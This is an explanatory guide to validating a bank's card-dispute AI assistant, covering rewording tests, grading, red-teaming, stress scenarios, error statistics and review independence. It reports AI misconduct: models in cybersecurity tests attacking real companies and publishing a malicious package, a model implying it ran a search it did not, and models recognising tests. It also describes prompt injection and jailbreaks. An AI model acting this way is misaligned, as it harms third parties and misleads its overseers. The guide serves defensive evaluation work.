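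A score of 1.000 means only that average accuracy didn't fall, so GPT-5.5 could still have succeeded on different tasks in different wordings. The airline test has only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 that contained errors, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two models. A bank using a recent model can reasonably expect less trouble with wording than the older studies suggest, but it should still measure how often rewording a question turns a right answer wrong.

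### Is the grading to blame?

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers marked the answers. Older studies often used rigid grading, which looks for an answer in a fixed format or compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. A model that answers correctly in an unexpected form then loses the mark. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model, had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 versions under rigid grading, but only half a point when a language model judged whether each answer meant the right thing.

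This is convincing for average scores and casts doubt on some of the dramatic early results, but it is less convincing for individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the answers, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict in all 12 versions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it was 52%. They read these figures as evidence of stability, but the verdict on the remaining questions changed between versions. They varied the instructions and the answer format while keeping the content of the questions the same, so their test provides little evidence about customers who phrase a question in their own way.

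Other studies found that models were sensitive to rewording even when grading didn't rely on rigid matching. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four language models as graders and accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed, including the two strongest. In the airline test, Rabanser and colleagues ignored the wording of the answer and checked whether the agent had left the customer database in the correct final state. GPT-5.2 still lost about 13% of its accuracy on reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues' other set of tasks requires an exact match, so Hua and colleagues' objection could apply there.

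Flexible grading can also add variation. A model grader may change its verdict when only the wording of its instructions changes, so *JudgeSense* tested model graders on 880 items, using two sets of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Human markers can differ too, so the same two people should mark all ten answers to a question. Otherwise, a difference between markers could look like a change in the assistant.

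### Hostile input

Rewording tests simulate customers who want a correct answer. Some people will instead try to make the assistant break its rules, and Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their study. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the risk of attack high for generative systems and recommend testing for it extensively.

The attacker may be the user, who might try to make the system promise a refund or reveal another customer's details. This is called jailbreaking. The attacker may also be someone outside the conversation who hides instructions in a document the system will read, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives the bank's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's message as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction from the bank.

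Hidden instructions can harm a customer who has done nothing wrong. Someone might plant text in a document that makes the assistant give every customer the wrong deadline, and a filter that checks only customers' messages would miss it. The card-dispute assistant retrieves only the bank's own policies, so an attacker would need access to those files or to material the bank copies into them. The risk would be much greater if the assistant also read receipts and emails supplied by customers or merchants.

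**Defining success.** Before the test, the validator writes down which outcomes count as a successful attack and how serious each one is. A third person should be able to confirm each outcome from the log, such as a promised refund or a lookup of someone else's transactions. A strange or rude reply doesn't count unless it is on the list. Rabanser and colleagues provide a useful model in their safety checks for the airline. They looked for unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, missing identity checks and evasion of policy, and read the whole record of each conversation as well as the final result.

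To test whether the assistant follows hidden instructions, the validator can add a harmless, marked instruction to a test copy of the documents and run the same conversation with and without it. The attack succeeds if the assistant does what the instruction specifies only when the instruction is present.

A determined attacker can keep trying, so the result of a hostile test depends on how much effort the testers make. The bank should fix the number of testers, their skills, their hours and their access in advance. Testers who can read the assistant's instructions usually find weaknesses faster, and an attacker might obtain those instructions anyway. The effort should reflect what an attacker could gain, so an assistant that can issue refunds needs a longer test than one that only explains policy.

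A useful report might say that two experienced testers, with 40 hours each and access to the instructions, achieved two of four listed outcomes, the first after six hours. It should also say how often each successful attack worked when the testers repeated it in new conversations. An attack that works once in 20 attempts is still serious, because an attacker can keep trying. If the testers found nothing, the report should say they found nothing in 80 hours, without calling the assistant secure.

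### Fixed lists and testers who adapt

A fixed list of known attacks is easy to run and repeat, but it understates what a capable attacker can do. Vendors and developers may have seen the list and trained a model or written a filter to block those attacks. The list also doesn't change when an attack fails, whereas a human attacker reads the refusal, works out what caused it and tries something else.

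Suppose 3 of 300 attacks on a list succeed, or 1%. If someone made 100 separate attempts, each with that chance, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, and one who finds any of the three successful attacks can reuse it.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) shows how effective a deliberate search for errors can be on ordinary questions. It describes a language model trained to reword questions so that their meaning stays the same but a right answer becomes wrong. This model was trained against one small model, and its rewordings also caused errors in others, including GPT-5. An attacker could likewise develop rewordings on a freely available model before trying them on the bank's assistant. Validators can also use automated searches to test many more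 rewordings than people could by hand.

The fixed list is still useful after a repair. The testers add each successful attack to it, and the developer reruns the list after every change to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. But blocking the exact words of an attack may not fix the underlying weakness, so the testers also need time to attack the repaired version.

Repairs can also harm ordinary customers. A stricter filter might block an angry message about a missing refund because it resembles an attempt to force a refund. After each repair, the validator should rerun the emotional and false-premise wordings and count how many legitimate questions the assistant now refuses to answer.

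## Failure modes, stress scenarios and rare serious errors

The earlier tests measured how often the assistant answers ordinary questions acceptably, whether they are phrased as customers phrase them or in harder wording. Those tests are poorly suited to finding a critical error that affects one customer in a thousand. To look for such errors, the validator lists the ways the assistant could do serious harm and builds stress scenarios to test for each one.

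### Listing what could go wrong

Published lists of risks are a reasonable place to start. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, for example, list invented facts, toxic language, leaks of confidential data and use beyond the approved purpose. But the same list would fit a marketing tool, so a validator can't use it to identify which invented fact would cost a cardholder money. Under NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), each organisation would similarly design its assessment around its own objectives.

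Reviewers can make a better list of stress scenarios by following a customer through a dispute and asking at each step what harm a wrong answer would do. Staff who handle complaints should help, because they know which mistakes customers can't undo.

| Failure | Likely cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented fact:** the assistant names a form that doesn't exist | No policy covers the question | The customer loses days looking for the form | A filter compares answers with the retrieved passages | Ask about situations the policies leave out |
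| **Omission:** it leaves out a required document | The search misses one of the relevant passages | The bank rejects a valid claim | A fixed rule checks for each document | Ask questions whose full answer needs several passages |
| **Outdated source:** it quotes last year's rule | The old policy is still in the collection | The customer follows the wrong procedure | Each document has an effective date | Ask about every rule that changed in the past year |
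| **Needless refusal:** it won't discuss a charge because the message mentions fraud | A filter is too strict | The customer gives up | Customers can ask for a member of staff | Send legitimate questions containing words the filter looks for |
| **Disclosure of private data:** it repeats another customer's details | A worked example came from a real conversation | The bank breaches a customer's privacy | Software searches the examples for card numbers | Ask for a sample of a successful claim |
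| **Agreement with a mistaken customer:** it accepts a false deadline | The model goes along with a confident claim | The customer abandons a valid claim | The instructions require a check against policy | State limits that are too short and too long |
| **Wrong or irreversible action:** it withdraws the wrong dispute | The customer has two open disputes and writes "cancel it" | The customer may be unable to reopen the claim | Staff approve each withdrawal | Send ambiguous requests to a test account |

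The last row applies only if the bank later gives the assistant tools that can change a dispute. The fourth column is open to doubt because the design review showed that the filter in the first row passes any error that the retrieved passages support.

The validator can decide which failures to test first by adapting a formula from credit risk. Lenders calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity.

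Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, on the assumption that a reviewer can't intercept the action in time. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, but the result is still a useful design rule. If nobody can reopen a withdrawn dispute, a check the next morning comes too late, so the bank needs to require approval before the withdrawal.

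### Building the scenarios

Many serious failures occur only when several conditions are present at once. Suppose the validator varies the type of purchase, the age of the charge, how much the customer mentions and the state of the policy documents. With three values for each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A well-chosen set of nine scenarios can include every pair of values, and software testers often stop there. But the concert failure predicted in the design review needs three particular values together: a purchase for later delivery, a charge several months old, and a customer who doesn't mention what they bought. The nine scenarios have only a one-in-three chance of including that combination. Marking all 81 takes about eight hours, so the validator should run them all. Covering only pairs should be kept for longer lists of conditions, since ten conditions with three values each would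 give 59,049 combinations.

Reverse stress testing works backwards from an unacceptable outcome. Banks already do this with their finances by assuming that the bank has failed and asking what could have caused it. Here the outcome might be that a customer with a valid claim misses the deadline because of the assistant. The assistant could have given the wrong date, given the right date but left the customer thinking that the conversation itself had opened the dispute, or passed the customer to a queue that nobody reached in time. A marker might accept every sentence in the last two conversations, so a validator who started from the answers would probably miss these failures.

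Past incidents are a third source. The bank's complaint records show which misunderstandings have already cost customers money, and the validator can change the details so that the resulting test isn't already in the developer's test set. Incidents elsewhere can reveal failures that nobody at the bank has thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the company's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A card-dispute assistant might similarly imply that it had checked a customer's account when it had not.

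When inputs have no ready-made categories, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend using embeddings to group similar ones, so that a sample covers every group. The validator can also use these groups to look for weak spots. Suppose the validator sorts the 500 fresh questions into 20 groups of 25, and one group, about charges in foreign currencies, has 9 of the 65 failures. That is a 36% failure rate, against 13% overall. But if all the groups were equally hard, the worst of the 20 would typically have six or seven failures by chance, and there would be about a 6% chance of one with nine or more. The validator should therefore write and test new foreign-currency questions before reporting a weakness.

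### When something around the assistant fails

An assistant can also harm customers when its model works normally but something around it doesn't. To test for this, the validator can delete a policy document from the test copy, put back an expired one, or make a tool return nothing. In each case the assistant should say it can't answer, or pass the customer to a person, instead of guessing. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so these scenarios are worth running even if the tools rarely fail.

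The people who check or take over conversations can fail too. Suppose the assistant normally passes 2% of its 200,000 monthly conversations to staff, who can handle 6,000 a month. When a large concert promoter collapses, traffic rises by half, and the share passed to staff doubles because the questions are harder. Staff now receive 300,000 × 4% = 12,000 conversations, and 6,000 customers are still waiting at the end of the month. Someone with ten days left to dispute a charge could lose the claim, but a test of the assistant alone would count that conversation as a success because the assistant was right to pass it on.

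A language model can cheaply play the customer in scenarios with several turns. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Nubank, a digital bank whose busiest support agent in Brazil handles questions about cards. Simulated customers reply to whatever the agent writes, and another program answers the agent's tool calls with invented but consistent results. The researchers compared four versions of an earlier agent, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each, and found that the simulated and real scores were highly correlated across versions. Four versions are too few to establish how reliable the method is, and Nubank still confirms promising changes in live trials. The method also doesn't test the bank's real systems, because no tool call reaches them.

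### What a test without failures allows

The developer found no critical errors in 400 answers. If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 400 answers the limit is 0.75%, or about 1,490 critical errors a month. A system with any higher rate would have produced at least one critical error in more than 95% of such tests. The limit is not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. A quick approximation of the limit is 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of answers tested.

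| Independent answers, none with a critical error | Highest rate still allowed | Critical errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1,490 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 200 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 20 |

Ruling out a critical error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 answers with no critical errors. Two people would need about 300 hours in total to mark them. A single critical error would raise the requirement to about 4,740 answers.

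The limit is valid only if the answers are independent, the questions are a random sample of real ones and the markers recognise every critical error. Ten wordings of each of 300 questions don't count as 3,000 independent cases. If the markers would notice only 80% of critical errors, the limit for 400 answers must be divided by 0.8, which raises it from 0.75% to about 0.93%.

### Weighting the results back to real use

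Stress scenarios find rare errors with far fewer cases because they concentrate on the situations where errors are likely. The validator then has to convert the result into a rate for ordinary use. Suppose that 2% of conversations involve an exception that changes the usual deadline. The validator writes 300 scenarios of this kind, and the assistant makes a critical error in 9 of them, or 3%. The estimate for real use is

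200,000 × 0.02 × 9 ÷ 300 = 120 critical errors a month.

A random test would probably have missed this problem. At 120 errors a month, the overall rate is 0.06%, so a random sample of 400 questions would contain no such error about 79% of the time.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only nine errors. The 95% interval for 9 out of 300 runs is about 1.4% to 5.6%, which corresponds to 55 to 225 errors a month. The 2% share is also uncertain, but it is easy to measure because someone only has to sort enquiries by type, without marking any answers. If 100 of 5,000 recent enquiries involve such an exception, the 95% interval for the share is 1.6% to 2.4%.

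The calculation also assumes that the 300 scenarios resemble real conversations of that kind. Purchases for later delivery make up a quarter of those conversations (0.5% of all traffic), so the validator wrote 75 scenarios about later delivery and 225 about other exceptions. Eight of the nine errors are in the 75, mostly where the customer doesn't mention what they bought, as predicted in the design review. If the validator had made all 300 scenarios about later delivery, the failure rate would have been about 11%, and applying the 2% share would have given more than 400 errors a month, over three times too many. When a test over-represents some cases, each result should be weighted by the share of such cases in real use divided by their share in the test.

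The figure of 120 a month covers only this kind of question. For other questions, the best evidence is still the clean test, which is consistent with up to about 1,490 a month, so the bank can't treat 120 as the total.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared in any test. A question can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if the first hundred answers are fine. They estimate this chance, *p*, for each question in a small test and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how high the riskiest question would score in a much larger set.

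For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions typically has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, to 2.25 for 10,000 and 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would have about a 2% chance of a bad answer, 20 times the highest chance in the test of 1,000.

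When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but with an error of up to that size, an estimate of 120 a month could mean a true figure anywhere from 12 to 1,200. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, and the forecasts depend heavily on which ten test questions happen to score highest. Most of the experiments calculated *p* from the model's own word probabilities, which a bank may not be able to get from its vendor. Without them, a validator would have to ask each question hundreds of times or more.

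Later methods reduce the number of questions needed. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break one rare event into a series of more common ones. They score a batch of answers for severity, keep the worst share, generate prompts similar to the ones that produced those answers, and repeat. If they keep the worst 10% twice and then find that 20% of the last batch reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But they tested only excessively long and repetitive output, which has a natural scale of severity, whereas a deadline is mostly right or wrong. Their prompts also come from random points in another model's embedding space, and they warn that the results don't estimate rates in real use.

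*PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of efficiently generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by brute force and training the model to produce more. For a bank that can't retrain its vendor's model, targeted scenarios with weighting remain more practical.

Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's error rate more directly. They take real conversations with an earlier model, delete everything after a customer's message and have the new model write the next reply. The error rate in these replies is the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results. Among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where the replays could be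 compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

Overall, the forecasts of actual rates were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better where rates changed a lot. The largest error was for the calculator behaviour, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 35.2, mainly because the replay system differed from the live one. Replays will also usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, with the same weighting as in the bank's example.

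### Are the scenarios realistic?

Stress scenarios can be contrived, as developers often object. A determined author can make almost any system fail, and a failure that needs six unlikely coincidences may never happen to a customer. Weighting scenarios by how often they occur partly addresses this, because a scenario that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the monthly estimate. The validator can also start from a real enquiry, change as little as possible, and ask dispute staff whether they have seen anything like the result. If they haven't, the validator should report the failure without a rate. The failure may still matter if the harm would be severe.

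Another problem is that a language model may be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests and wrongly labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

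*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found the same ability in all 12 models it examined. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. Models may also detect tests without showing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test and real prompts in all six models studied, so a validator can't rule out recognition by reading a model's output.

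It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one 2025 study, altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A 2026 study added or removed written remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on open models' answers. Even so, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

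There is little reason to expect a model to answer a question about a deadline differently in a test. The risk is greater for scenarios about private data or unauthorised actions, which look more like safety tests. To check whether the scenarios are recognisable as tests, the validator can mix 100 scenario messages with 100 real enquiries and ask the assistant's underlying model to pick out the tests. If it succeeds, the scenarios need rewriting. After launch, the bank can also compare the test error rate with the error rate in similar live conversations.

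### When the test environment is not what it seems

In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests it had thought were sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three cases, found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed.

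In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked the real company instead. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, which it had found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

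Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite strong evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. One of its monitoring systems had a similar weakness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw the actions alone. A validator who uses a language model as a grader should have it judge the assistant's actions without seeing the assistant's justification.

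Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated that combination, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic is unsure how realistic these figures are. The newer models did harm only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. So a model that recognises a test can look either more dangerous or safer than it would be in real use.

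Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped to expose the fault sooner. A bank needs similar checks, especially if its assistant can take actions. Before running any scenario, the validator should try to reach an outside website, the live card system and the email server from inside the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails. The scenarios should use invented customers, and someone should check afterwards that no live record has changed. Writing in the instructions that the system is isolated is not enough, since Anthropic did that too.

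Clear limits on what the system may access also help. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The bank can set such limits without revealing that a scenario is a test, for example by telling the assistant to open only the records of the customer it is talking to. The same instruction should apply after launch.

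## Turning findings into decisions, and keeping the reviewer independent

The validator of the card-dispute assistant has two results that the bank must act on. Human markers accepted 435 of the 500 fresh answers, 27 short of the 462 the bank had required. The assistant also made critical errors in 8 of 75 scenarios about purchases for later delivery. These results won't make customers safer until someone with the authority to change or stop the launch uses them.

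### Writing a finding

A finding states the developer's claim and the evidence against it. It also gives the severity, the cause if known, who must fix the problem and by when, and the test for closing the finding.

| | Finding 1: overall accuracy | Finding 2: later-delivery deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 94.0% of answers are acceptable | Testing found no critical errors |
| Contrary evidence | People accepted 87.0% of 500 fresh answers | 8 critical errors in 75 scenarios, or about 107 a month in real use |
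| Severity | High: the score is below the bank's bar | High: customers give up valid claims |
| Cause | Partly known: complicated cases score only 80.9% | Probable: the search misses the document with the exception |
| Owner | Head of the development team | Manager of the policy documents |
| Deadline | Eight weeks, and before launch | Three weeks, and before launch |
| Closing test | At least 462 acceptable answers to 500 new questions | No critical errors in 299 new scenarios |

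Severity depends on the harm and on whether anyone can undo it. Finding 1 covers 26,000 unacceptable answers a month and finding 2 only about 107, but many of the 26,000 would just make a customer ask again. The cause of finding 2 remains "probable" until the validator supplies the missing document by hand and the errors stop. The validator should leave the design of the repair to the developer, because a validator who designs it will later review their own work.

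Both sides should agree on the closing test before the repair starts. For finding 2, another 75 scenarios would be too few. Even if they produced no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3.9%, or 39 errors among the 1,000 later-delivery conversations a month. With 299 error-free scenarios, the upper limit falls to 1%, or 10 errors a month, and marking them takes two people about 30 hours in total. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail this test about a quarter of the time.

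### The decision, and the right to contest it

The bank can approve the assistant, limit what it may be used for, add a safeguard, delay the launch or refuse it. Refusal makes sense when no plausible repair would make the assistant better than a simpler tool. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally expect validation before first use, but allow exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. When an exception is made, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could sensibly apply the same rule. It should also give each exception an expiry date, because otherwise the exception may become permanent.

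The validator recommends a decision, and someone who doesn't gain from the launch, such as the chief risk officer or a risk committee, should make it. If that person or committee accepts a risk against the validator's advice, the file should record who accepted it and why.

Developers need a way to contest findings, because validators make mistakes too. Suppose the developer argues that 12 of the 65 failed answers were acceptable. A third marker, who doesn't know the earlier verdicts, rereads them and agrees about all 12. The score rises to 447 out of 500, still below the pass mark. But a developer has no reason to appeal answers that the markers wrongly accepted, so the third marker also rereads 65 accepted answers, drawn at random, and rejects 2. At that rate, about 13 of the 435 accepted answers are wrong, which cancels the 12 gained on appeal.

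Disputes about severity are harder to settle because there is no correct answer to check against. One possible model is the appeals board that the OCC proposed in February 2026 for banks that dispute its examiners' decisions. According to National Law Review's *OCC Proposes Rule to Restructure Supervisory Appeals Process* (2026), the board would consider each case afresh, without deferring to the examiners. A bank's risk committee could do the same with a validator's findings. That would protect a developer from a stubborn validator, but it would also give a well-connected developer a second chance to argue, so the finding should stay in force until the committee has ruled.

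### Delay, or a smaller launch

The bank could defend either of two decisions about the card-dispute assistant. It could delay the launch until the developer has closed both findings, or it could launch the assistant only for single ordinary purchases, where it scored 92.0%, and leave complicated cases to the staff who handle them now.

Suppose a conversation costs $4 with staff and $0.50 with the assistant. The full launch would then save $700,000 a month, so a three-month delay would cost $2.1 million. Ordinary purchases make up 55% of conversations, or 110,000 a month, so the smaller launch would save about $385,000 a month, before subtracting the cost of conversations the assistant passes to staff.

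The smaller launch would produce 8,800 unacceptable answers a month. Delaying the launch wouldn't avoid all of them, because staff also make mistakes. If staff answer 95% of ordinary questions acceptably, they already give 5,500 unacceptable answers a month, and the assistant would add 3,300. The bank should have the same people mark a sample of staff answers before it decides.

The smaller launch also needs safeguards. Sorting questions by type won't keep out the concert customer who doesn't mention the concert, because that customer looks like any other with an old charge. A better safeguard is for the assistant to pass a conversation to staff whenever it is about to say that a claim is too late. If that happens in 3% of the 110,000 monthly conversations, and the assistant passes on another 2% for other reasons, staff receive 5,500 a month, which is within their capacity of 6,000. If traffic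 rises by half, they receive 8,250 and a queue builds, as in the earlier stress scenario.

Software has to recognise those answers first, including ones that never use the words "too late". If it catches all 59 varied examples, the validator can rule out a miss rate above 5%. At a 5% miss rate, about 5 of the 107 monthly errors would still reach customers. The sorting will make mistakes too. If it lets a tenth of the 90,000 complicated conversations through, the assistant will give about 1,700 more unacceptable answers a month.

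The bank also could not start the smaller launch at once. The 92.0% comes from 275 answers, and its interval runs from 88.8% to 95.2%. The bank also picked this group after seeing that it did well, so the score may be too high. A new sample would need about 710 answers for a score of 92% to put the whole interval above the bar, and a system whose true rate is 92% would score that high only about half the time.

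Delay is probably better if the developer can fix the assistant within a few weeks, since the smaller launch requires much of the same testing. If complicated cases will take many months to fix, the smaller launch looks better, provided the staff queue has room.

### When to review again

A validation result applies to one version of the system, used for one purpose. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may reassess each use when material changes occur. The bank has to decide which changes are material, and it should do so before the developer has one waiting.

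| Change | Least that the validator should repeat |
|---|---|
| A policy document | Check the stored passages; rerun the scenarios for that rule and its exceptions |
| Instructions or worked examples | Rerun the old questions and known attacks; mark a small fresh sample |
| Base model or retrieval method | Full fresh sample, rewording tests and stress scenarios |
| A tool that can change an account | The whole review, starting with the design |
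| A new product or group of customers | Redefine the population and draw a fresh sample from it |
| A critical error in live use | Build new scenarios from the incident and look for related failures |

Vendors sometimes change a model without telling anyone. The bank can run the developer's 400 questions every night to detect such changes, although the questions no longer show how good the assistant is. Five reruns averaged 375 passes, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the bank raises an alarm at 368 or fewer, chance alone should trigger it about once in 600 nights. If an update lowers the average by 8 questions, or 2 percentage points, the alarm has about a 75% chance of sounding on any one night. These figures are rough because five runs give only a loose estimate of the normal variation.

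Each night's score should be compared with the score of the version the validator reviewed, not with the previous night's. Otherwise, a slow decline of one question a week would never set off the alarm. The nightly run should also include some later-delivery scenarios, since an update could make results on those much worse without changing the average.

### Does independence make reviewers more accurate?

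The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. For 233 plants chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers went back to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

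Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared reports by the same auditor. So the old results can't be explained by a few dishonest firms. But the experiment changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The auditors also measured a quantity that a second engineer could measure again, whereas two competent people can disagree about a chatbot's answer.

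A bank could copy most of the design. The business unit that wants the launch shouldn't choose the validator or pay for the review from its own budget, and someone other than the validator should re-mark a random 20% of the answers. These repeat checks may matter most for a validation team that is already separate, because they let the bank measure the team's accuracy.

### JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model

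In 2012, a separate model review group at JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model for estimating value at risk in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which was building up very large positions in credit derivatives. Value at risk is the daily loss that a portfolio should stay within on a chosen share of days, here 95%. In January the office was over its limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the new model cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million.

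Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 10 to 12, the change is 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. The error halved the measured changes, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 on the losses and found that the model's reviewers knew staff copied numbers between spreadsheets by hand and that this invited errors. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process. They also accepted very limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the losses that followed. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook the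 operational flaws.

The bank went back to the old model in May, and the trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. The positions caused those losses, and a correct model might not have prevented them. But approving the new model halved the risk figure just when the business had exceeded its limit, which should have prompted a line-by-line explanation of the drop. Recalculating one rate change by hand would have exposed the error.

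### Rigour and organisational structure

In guidance issued in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how a bank organises its risk management. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since a separate group did a poor review. But that case also involved pressure from the business, which separation is supposed to help reviewers resist. The agencies also recognised that development and validation groups can have conflicting incentives, and wrote that clear roles should address this and other conflicts of interest.

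The practical argument for separate teams is that outsiders can see who reports to whom but can't easily see how carefully somebody read 500 answers. A bank that relies on rigour alone needs some way to measure it, such as planting 20 known errors in the material and counting how many the validator finds. If the validator finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate still runs from about 68% to 99%, so the bank would have to pool results from several reviews to get a more precise estimate.

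The OCC suggests making the review more independent when the stakes are higher, which seems a sensible compromise. A small bank may not be able to afford a separate team to review a tool that drafts internal memos, and could have two development teams review each other's work. For a tool that tells customers whether they have lost their right to a refund, the reviewer's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the launch.

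### Outside review of frontier models

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to let outsiders review them. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal.

For the first of these reviews, of a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts. For the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) assessed the passages Anthropic wanted to keep private and reviewed versions from February and March, because Anthropic was revising the report at the time. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section on automated research in another Anthropic report. In reviews like these,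 the outside reviewer looks for flaws in the company's argument.

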